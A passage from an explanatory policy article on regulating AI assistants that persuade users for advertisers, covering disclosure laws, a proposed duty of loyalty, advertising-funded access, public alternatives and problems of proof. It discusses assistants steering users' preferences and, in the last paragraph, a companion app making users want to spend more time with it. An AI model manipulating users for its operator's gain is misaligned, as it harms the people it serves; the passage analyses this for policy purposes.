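The government has more freedom to require factual disclosures than to restrict speech, so Magaziner's bill would probably survive a constitutional challenge more easily than a ban on persuasive assistants. Balkin argues that a duty of loyalty could survive too, since the law already regulates what doctors and lawyers say to their patients and clients. Courts haven't settled how far the Constitution protects what a chatbot writes.

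Advertising also pays for free access. If a law made advertising unprofitable, people who could afford a subscription would keep their assistant, while others might lose theirs, much as British savers with little money lost their financial advisers. The University of Sydney article suggests a publicly funded alternative and cites Apertus, a Swiss model without advertising. But a government that funds an assistant could have its own reasons to influence people through it, and the assistant would have to be good enough for people to choose it.

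The hardest problem is proof, since even the company can only estimate what a user would have wanted without its assistant. A law that requires proof of a changed preference will seldom succeed, but punishing influence without that proof could make companies afraid to recommend anything. Rules about payments avoid this problem, but they also forbid commissions to advisers who would have been honest anyway. They also don't cover persuasion that no outsider pays for, such as a companion app that makes its users want to spend more time with it.
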